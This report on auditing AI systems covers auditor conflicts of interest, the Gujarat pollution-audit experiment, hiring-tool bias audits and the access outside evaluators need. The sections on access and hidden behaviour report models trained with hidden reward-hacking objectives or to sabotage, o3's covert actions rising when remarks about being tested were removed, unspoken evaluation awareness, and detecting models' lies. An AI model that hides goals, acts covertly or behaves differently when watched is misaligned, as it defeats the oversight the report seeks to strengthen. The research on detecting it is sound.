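An evaluator that charges nothing can still need the company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that assess AI, point out that developers take part voluntarily, so an assessor may avoid findings that could make it lose access to the next model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, has received help from AI companies for years, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes its acknowledgement that they gave it non-public access and computing credits. Other assessors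 have less to lose. Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but "by no means an existential threat" to Redwood.

### Deliberate leniency and unconscious bias

Suppose a vendor wants an impact ratio above 0.8 for women, meaning their selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. An auditor who calculates 0.72 but reports 0.81 to satisfy the vendor commits fraud. Another auditor has to decide whether to count applicants who abandoned the form halfway, and he honestly comes to think they should be left out. This raises the ratio from 0.78 to 0.81, so the vendor gets the same figure without fraud.

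*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that accountants' problems come mostly from "moral seduction", in which gradual pressure leads professionals who would refuse a bribe to see matters as their client does. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the same ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average about 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor, even though the cases were hypothetical and no fee was at stake.

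The threat of punishment can deter an auditor who knows he is doing wrong, but it will do little to deter one who believes he has done nothing wrong. AI audits leave more room for unintentional error than most audits do, because the auditor often has to choose the test, the comparison group and the pass mark.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Audit firms reply that customers will take a report seriously only if they trust its author, so a firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them. On this view, lenient auditors already lose business, so no regulator is needed to discipline them.

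Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had this incentive when it audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Enron was not too big for the firm as a whole to lose. A reader who responded to Buck's notes on AI assessment had given that as the reason Andersen stayed quiet about Enron's fraud. But *The Fall of Enron* (Healy and Palepu, 2003) puts Enron's fees at roughly 27% of what Andersen's Houston office earned from auditing public companies. The partners who dealt with Enron had a great deal to lose by offending it, while the whole firm bore the risk to Andersen's name.

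Damage to Andersen's reputation did drive clients away in 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that year after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court later overturned. By then Enron's shareholders had lost their money. It also took Enron's bankruptcy to expose the bad audits, and a biased hiring tool seldom causes such a visible failure.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Both agencies had reputations to protect, which may limit this sort of bias but evidently did not remove it.

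### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues cite that comparison as background to their own experiment, which is the best evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make them more truthful. The experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each factory hires and pays a certified firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in waste water and chimney gases.

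This system already had safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed false reports. But taking all the readings at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants were paying about 24,000 (some $480) for an audit, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

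The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old rules and chose 233 at random for new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
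- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

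Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and these firms reported compliance less often at the plants with the new rules. This suggests that the difference didn't arise simply because better auditors volunteered for the new scheme. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when it was in their financial interest.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The difference came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished hardest. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules inflate the 0.21 figure, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The reform improved compliance with the law far less than it improved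 the honesty of the reports. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Nobody can say which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had no comparison group without the bonus that year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, and without back-checks, auditors paid a generous flat fee could still take bribes.

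Doubling government inspections of the plants had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a policy report on the same project, gives preliminary results from a scheme that raised inspections from about two a year to four. The inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

### What AI auditors cannot copy from Gujarat

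The back-checks worked because an engineer could cheaply take a second reading at the same chimney with the same method and compare it with the first. A second firm can check some AI findings the same way, for example by recalculating the impact ratio from the same hiring records in an afternoon. This will catch an auditor who reported 0.81 instead of 0.72, but if the vendor left some applicants out of the records, both firms will get the same wrong answer.

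There is no reference measurement of whether a model would deceive its operators, or how much it would help a determined criminal. Two competent teams may use different methods and disagree without either being careless or dishonest. If the first team's accuracy were judged against the second team's findings, an accuracy bonus would pay the first team for predicting those findings.

Gujarat's regulator also had legal limits to enforce and could have a plant's electricity cut off, so a truthful report had consequences. There were hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, enough to assign auditors at random. Only a few companies develop leading AI models, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are probably a few hundred specialist staff evaluating them at non-profits and government institutes. Random assignment would make little difference when only two or three teams are qualified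 for a particular job.

An overseer could test the auditors instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the client secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For the screening tool, an engineer could alter a copy so that it takes five points off every CV that mentions a women's college, and the overseer could see which audit firms find the change. Nobody would need to know what flaws the real product has. The weakness is that a firm will work harder than usual if it suspects a test.

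A meter reading leaves little room for honest misjudgement, so the auditors in the Gujarat experiment were mostly making numbers up. The new rules made fabrication less profitable, but nobody has shown that they would also correct an auditor of AI systems whose honest judgement is biased towards the client.

### Two paid audits of hiring tools

Two hiring companies published paid audits around the start of 2021. HireVue, which sells software that scores recorded job interviews, hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and well-known critic of harmful algorithms. ORCAA looked at one use of the product, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. HireVue's announcement quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised" with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected in *Independent auditors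 are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021). He found that it did not support a conclusion about all of HireVue's assessments, and that ORCAA had not examined those that critics objected to most, such as the ones that analysed applicants' faces. (HireVue announced at the same time that it had given up facial analysis.)

Publicity about an accurate audit report can still be misleading when the client chooses the scope and writes the press release. An auditor can guard against this by reserving the contractual right to approve or correct any public summary.

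Pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play short computer games, paid a team from Northeastern University to audit its software. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe the work in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The researchers read the source code and tested the narrow claim that the company checks each model against a common US benchmark for selection rates before a client uses it. They found that the code did what the company said. They did not examine whether the games predict who will be good at a job.

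This audit had a precise question, and its scope and methods are public. But Pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper, so it is hard to tell which judgements are the auditors' and which are the company's. No second team repeated either audit, so readers cannot tell whether the fee influenced the results.

### The evaluators Anthropic is paying for

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) then named the consultancy Accenture as a partner. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. The $2 billion in the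 headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the sum of these two investments, not an audit fee.

Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledged in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a deal in which the two companies would form a joint business group and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. They would also invest together in a centre inside Accenture that designs products for its clients.

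Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial condition, since even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Andersen, Enron's auditor, would have met it too. How much Faculty's managers need the contract matters more, as does whether a colleague who sells Claude projects can affect their careers. A damaging finding about Claude would also be awkward for the consultants who recommend Claude to clients.

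Anthropic values Accenture partly for its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which Accenture gained by selling AI projects. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), Accenture had struck a similar deal with OpenAI days before, so it could survive a dispute with either developer, but it still profits when clients buy AI. Hiring a traditional audit firm would not necessarily avoid this problem. Deloitte also helps its clients deploy Claude, as another Anthropic announcement shows.

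METR, which Anthropic has also given access, depends less on selling services. In its August 2026 funding update, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. However, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants' rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. Working next to the people one assesses may also change how one thinks. SE Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR.

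The first report under this arrangement appeared in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers that removals had affected the supporting evidence, which many commercial auditors cannot do. But readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust, so METR's social ties matter more than they would if outsiders could check its reasoning.

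### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing a paying client | Needs a law, or companies that keep paying voluntarily |
| Assignment by a third body | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The body needs expertise, and may send a poorly matched team |
| Rotation | Repeat business and long friendships | Each new team has to learn the system again |
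| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Hope of being hired by the auditee | Keeps scarce experts out of work they do well |
| Limits on consulting and equity | Larger contracts and share gains | Rules out some firms that know the product best |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Readers' ignorance of them | The conflict remains |

Rotation alone has a poor record, since Gujarat's auditors already rotated every three years. After Enron, three former heads of the US financial regulator asked Congress to require company auditors to rotate. Congress instead restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to their audit clients and created a board to oversee auditors, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

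Kalkar and colleagues propose going further for AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. The administrator would first discard technically weak plans, then compare prices and spread the work among qualified bidders. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a clean result or for finding more faults. The closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks is a reserve in the fund for repeat evaluations, which neither the paying companies nor the first evaluator could block.

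Kalkar and colleagues run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from compulsory evaluations. Their precedents are also weaker than they look. The compulsory fees that fund the US accounting board pay for overseeing auditors, not for the audits themselves. Britain's financial regulator is a closer model because it can appoint a reviewer and bill the firm under review.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests a voluntary fund that the leading developers would set up through the Frontier Model Forum. The fund could start sooner because it needs no legislation. But the developers' own association would organise it, and a company that disliked an assessment could stop contributing. Brundage and colleagues list insurers as another possible source of funding, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. That incentive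 is stronger for leaks that lead to lawsuits than for biased rejections that nobody discovers. Brundage and colleagues recommend no payment model because so little evidence exists on how the alternatives perform.

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the one evaluators have adopted themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and seven other organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, including disclosure of conflicts of interest. A reader should want to know that Accenture sells Claude projects, but knowing it may not help much. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the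 advice enough to make up for it.

The retailer and other employers that use the same screening tool could choose an auditor together without waiting for a national fund. They could make the vendor pay the full fee into a neutral account before work begins. They could also pay a second firm to recalculate a random fifth of the results without telling the first firm which fifth. The audit would cost more, as it did in Gujarat, where an honest audit cost nearly twice the going rate. The extra cost should be modest for impact ratios and similar figures, provided the vendor hands over the records.

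## Obtaining enough access

Once the vendor of the CV-screening tool hires an auditor, they must agree on what she may see. To compare selection rates, she mainly needs many test results. If she suspects hidden behavior in the model, she may have to examine its internal calculations, which belong to another company.

### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | A question it can help answer | Who can provide it |
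|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does a CV's score change when only the name changes? | The vendor |
| Probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers | Was a rejection a close call? | The AI company, or the vendor if it receives them |
| The reasoning that some models write before they answer | Did the model remark that it seemed to be under test? | The AI company |
| Activations | Does the model register an applicant's sex when its answer never mentions it? | The AI company |
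| Permission to retrain the model, or a version without safety measures | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | The AI company |
| Training data | Did past hiring decisions that favoured men shape the scores? | Whichever company did the training |
| Usage logs | What do employers actually ask the tool to do? | The vendor |
| Documents and staff interviews | Did the company follow its own rules for releases? | Each company, for its own |
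| Time and computing power | How rare a failure could the tests catch? | Whoever pays for the audit |

When *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* appeared in January 2024, publicly known external audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access. The paper lists the access that common auditing techniques require. An auditor who can see only a model's outputs can run test questions or write attacks by hand. White-box access also lets the auditor use gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter the output, so a program can search for damaging inputs much more efficiently.

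Black-box access also hides which part of a product produced a result. If the screening tool declines to rank applicants by age, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters because the vendor could later remove a filter without changing the model.

If the vendor had built the tool on an open-weight model, the auditor could download the weights and inspect them without asking the AI company. An employer that expects to need a deep audit should therefore ask which model a tool uses before buying it.

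### Why companies refuse

Companies give three main reasons for limiting access: trade secrets, security and users' privacy. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the security risks in detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts, some of them from AI developers. Google supported the project.

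A rival with a copy of the weights could run a model without paying to develop it. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs alone, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's models in this way. The vendor's logs raise a privacy problem because they contain the CVs of people who never agreed to show them to an auditor. Every extra login is also one more that criminals could steal, and an auditor's notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help an attacker.

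These risks are real, but most of the incidents in the RUSI report did not involve auditors. In the closest case, in February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers the files for its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Auditors rarely need the files themselves.

Hurel and colleagues also rate the risks of different kinds of access, relying largely on expert judgement. They rate permission to alter a model as the most dangerous and querying it as among the least. A vendor therefore has a weak case if it cites security when refusing to let an auditor run another 10,000 test CVs.

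Some companies have argued that auditors do not need deeper access. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this claim unsubstantiated.

Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite accounting standards as a precedent. At a minimum, the audit report should list what the auditor requested and did not receive.

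### Three experiments on how much access matters

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* left open when an auditor needs more than black-box access. Sarah Cen, one of its two authors, has since co-written a study of that question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the computing power for analysing the results.

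They used a *probe* in place of a human auditor. This was a small neural network that they trained on cases with known answers and then tested on new ones. They first gave the probe only the model's final answer. They then added probabilities or a similar measure of the model's confidence, followed by the activations of one hidden layer after another, starting nearest the output. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its answer. They measured computing power by the number of parameters in the probe, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They ran each combination of access and probe size 64 times.

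The probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, on invented data and deliberately made some fairer than others. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others. The number of queries per estimate ranged from 4 to 100, and the probe's size ranged from 500 to 200,000 parameters.

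A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. On this scale, 0.01 is one percentage point of difference between the groups. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The auditor can calculate the gap from the model's outputs alone, because it is the difference between two averages of them. Most of the error comes from having too few outputs. Suppose she tests 50 men and 50 women and the tool selects about one in five. Chance alone will typically shift the measured gap by about eight percentage points. With 1,500 of each, the shift will be about 1.5 points. Activations add little because they describe the same few applicants in more detail.

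More computing power helped partly because of the method used. For 100 queries, the probe received 5,450 numbers, and its smallest versions had only one unit in each layer to process them. An auditor who subtracts one group's average from the other's needs almost no computing power, but she still needs the queries.

The researchers next tested whether the probe could detect a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The vendor could cheat like this by scoring a stronger CV than the one the auditor sent. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers on invented data. To make the swapped answers hard to detect, they took each one from a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The probe had 1 to 1,400 queries per model and 500 to 100,000 parameters.

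The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe had only the final answer, it scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries it had. A swapped answer is a real answer from the real model, so a yes or no alone cannot show which input produced it. Activations keep traces of the input, and the first hidden layer, which handles the input directly, probably keeps some that later layers lose. A developer could fake the activations too, but would have to make several layers consistent with one another.

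Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did. The results depended heavily on how skilled the cheat was. When the researchers did not match the fakes for confidence, the model's confidence alone was enough to identify the fakes almost every time.

For the last task, detecting lies, the researchers used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They instructed each model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a simple statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. They trained it on 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model, and it had roughly 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

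The table gives detection scores at increasing levels of access. The scores for swapped answers are approximate averages over all numbers of queries and probe sizes, while those for lies come from 3,000 transcripts and the largest probe.

| Access (each row adds to the one above) | Swapped answers | Lies: Mistral | Lies: Gemma | Lies: Llama | Lies: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.50 | 0.798 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.855 |
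| Confidence or word probabilities | 0.58 | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Hidden layer nearest the output | 0.64 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| All hidden layers tested | 0.69 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

For detecting lies, access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit of seeing inside the model. On average, a probe with that layer and only 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Mistral was the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for the lack of access.

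The high scores exaggerate what an auditor could do, because the probe was tested on the same kind of lie it was trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tried it on new kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, it did no better than guessing on two of the models. Training on more transcripts could make it worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. The researchers suspect that the probe had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which was in the model's input but not in the part the probe was applied to. Those traces would be absent if a model lied without being told to.

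The experiments on fairness and swapped answers used classifiers that each had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, so their results are not a sound basis for deciding how many queries an audit of a commercial product needs.

The study is more useful as a guide to bargaining. If the AI company will not open its model, the auditor of the screening tool could accept that in return for thousands of extra queries, which would help her compare selection rates more than access to the model would. This would be a bad trade if she suspected the vendor of swapping answers.

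### Looking for what a model hides

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training. *Auditing hidden objectives* describes how they asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. Goyal and colleagues cite this result as evidence that access matters, since a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

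However, that team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game cannot show which mattered more. The team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that human auditors vary in skill and cannot replay a game once they know the answer.

Researchers have since built more test cases. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Anthropic has also run a blind game with three models that it trained to sabotage the company's work. It did not train them to hide the sabotage, so catching them would be weak evidence that auditors could catch a model that hides it.

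Apollo Research, which tests leading models for deception before their release, worries most about models that behave well because they recognise a test. Its 2026 paper with the auditing institute AVERI, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote before it acted. Removing remarks about a possible test raised o3's rate of covert actions, in which it concealed what it was doing, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with ordinary black-box access could not have edited the reasoning.

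An auditor cannot rely only on reading a model's output, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned such awareness at a rate of only 0.8%.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to receive a model's unedited reasoning and activations, permission to retrain it, and a version with fewer safety measures. If a developer can suppress a model's recognition of tests during its own checks, it should let outsiders do the same. Apollo conducts such evaluations, so it would benefit from this access, but the o3 experiment is a good reason to want it.

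All these researchers accept that outputs alone cannot settle some questions, but they differ on how much deeper access would help. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* recommends more access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny, while Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access barely improved their estimates of a fairness gap. Both can be right, because a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reach its decisions in a biased way. For example, a screening tool could select men and women at equal rates while marking down mothers, and an auditor would need more than those two rates to explain the scores.

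The disagreement with Apollo is harder to resolve. Apollo wants evaluators to receive activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness. The lie-detection results suggest that activations can expose one familiar kind of lie but be nearly useless for detecting another kind. But Goyal and colleagues did not test retraining, which Apollo also requests, or access to training data, which may have determined the outcome of Anthropic's auditing game. An auditor looking for deception has good reason to ask for access to the model's internals. If she finds no deception there, she should treat that as weak evidence of its absence unless her method has already detected the same kind of deception in a model where someone planted it.

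### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same company can differ greatly in what the auditors saw. To make these differences clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can support. Each level includes all the access provided at the levels below it.

| Level | Access and time | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
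|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, with written reasoning and probabilities; some internal documents; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals; samples of training logs and data; past incidents; interviews across the company; months | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
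| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; all training data; constant monitoring; power to examine anything; several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; checks on hardware; inspections at short notice; continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

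At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company tells her on trust. At AAL-2, she repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that it follows its procedures. Audits at both levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. AAL-3 is designed to catch most deliberate concealment, and someone other than the company must fund the audit. AAL-4 is for cases where trusting the developer would be too risky, such as checking that American and Chinese companies comply with an agreement between their governments.

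Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected the methods for AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

A buyer could easily overrate the label "audited to AAL-1". Brundage and colleagues concede that work at this level would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Auditors do not always get even that level of access. Goyal and colleagues point out that METR could not query the main model involved when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in August 2026.

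A single scale of access also hides how much an auditor knows about each question. An AAL-1 auditor with 100,000 queries could know more about a tool's selection rates than an AAL-3 auditor with 200. Reports should therefore state the access and number of queries behind each finding. Nobody has yet shown that audits at higher levels catch more problems, and no audits at the top two levels exist.

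### Secure access on site and from a distance

An auditor can study a model closely without taking a copy. In one arrangement, the auditor sends analyses to the company's computers, which run them on the model and return the results without releasing the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this "de facto white-box" access.

An auditor can also work in the company's offices or on a laptop that the company issues and monitors. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean rooms", in which a separate team reads secrets that neither side's managers may see. Working on site suits confidential documents and conversations with staff, and embedding evaluators in the company is the fullest form of it. A remote connection is better for tests that run for weeks, or for several auditors in different countries, though it creates more logins to protect.

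A more technical option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that can hide the auditor's tests from the company and the model from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, physical security keys and systems from which nobody can export data. They also want companies to review session logs and patterns of queries. But a company that can read the auditor's questions can train its model to answer them well. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from watching. A third party could perhaps keep the logs and open them only if someone suspected a leak.

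European rules do not specify how much access is enough. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues note that the code does not define appropriate access, so the parties still have to negotiate it.

### Testing without an invitation

Academics and journalists often test AI products without asking the company. This may break the company's terms of service, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend the testers' accounts for this work (a technical safe harbour).

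Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours, offered by governments as well as developers, for auditors who follow established good practice. They add that the protection must not create a gap in liability.

A safe harbour protects researchers from reprisals for their testing, but it gives them no more access than a customer has. That is enough to test a public chatbot for harmful answers. A safe harbour would hardly help researchers test the screening tool, because the vendor sells only to employers.

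The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for non-public data through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data, and their project must concern risks to society, such as harm to children. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides.

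The act also gives researchers access to data that is already public on a platform, but enforcement of that right has been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access, two years after opening the case. The act gives researchers data about large platforms, including how their algorithms recommend posts, but it would not allow anyone to send test CVs to the vendor's tool or to read the activations of the model behind it.

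The retailer can get access to a product like this more quickly by insisting, before it buys, on a contract that gives its auditor a set number of queries, the usage logs for the retailer's applicants and a copy of the scoring instructions. The vendor can provide all of these without the AI company opening its model.

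## Testing for bias

An auditor can test the CV-screening tool for bias in two main ways. She can compare how often it selects real applicants from different groups, or she can give it pairs of CVs that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name. New York City requires the first kind of test, and researchers have collected more than a hundred published examples. Outsiders often prefer the second kind because it needs no applicant records and sometimes no permission.

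### What New York's law requires

Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions in New York City. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. These duties fall on the organization that uses the tool, so the retailer would be responsible for the audit even though the vendor built the tool.

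The auditor starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that the tool passes to the next stage. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The law requires these figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, but not for age or disability.

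US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no passing score. The retailer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others. If a vendor advertises its tool as "compliant with Local Law 144", customers learn that someone calculated the ratios but not whether they were good.

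The four-fifths rule also does not account for the number of applicants. If the tool selects 10 of 50 men and 8 of 50 women, the women's ratio is 0.80. If it had rejected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.70, below the threshold. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and selection rates of 20% and 17%, the ratio is 0.85, which satisfies the rule, but a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. An auditor should therefore report the number of applicants in each group and a margin of error with every ratio.

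Some tools only score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this measure can hide a large gap. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the retailer, and 255 men and 245 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.96. But the retailer's recruiters see only the top fifth. If that group consists of 120 men and 80 women, the women's ratio at that cutoff is 0.67. The same tool can produce both ratios if men's scores are more spread out than women's. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting the gap at every possible cutoff.

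### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were.

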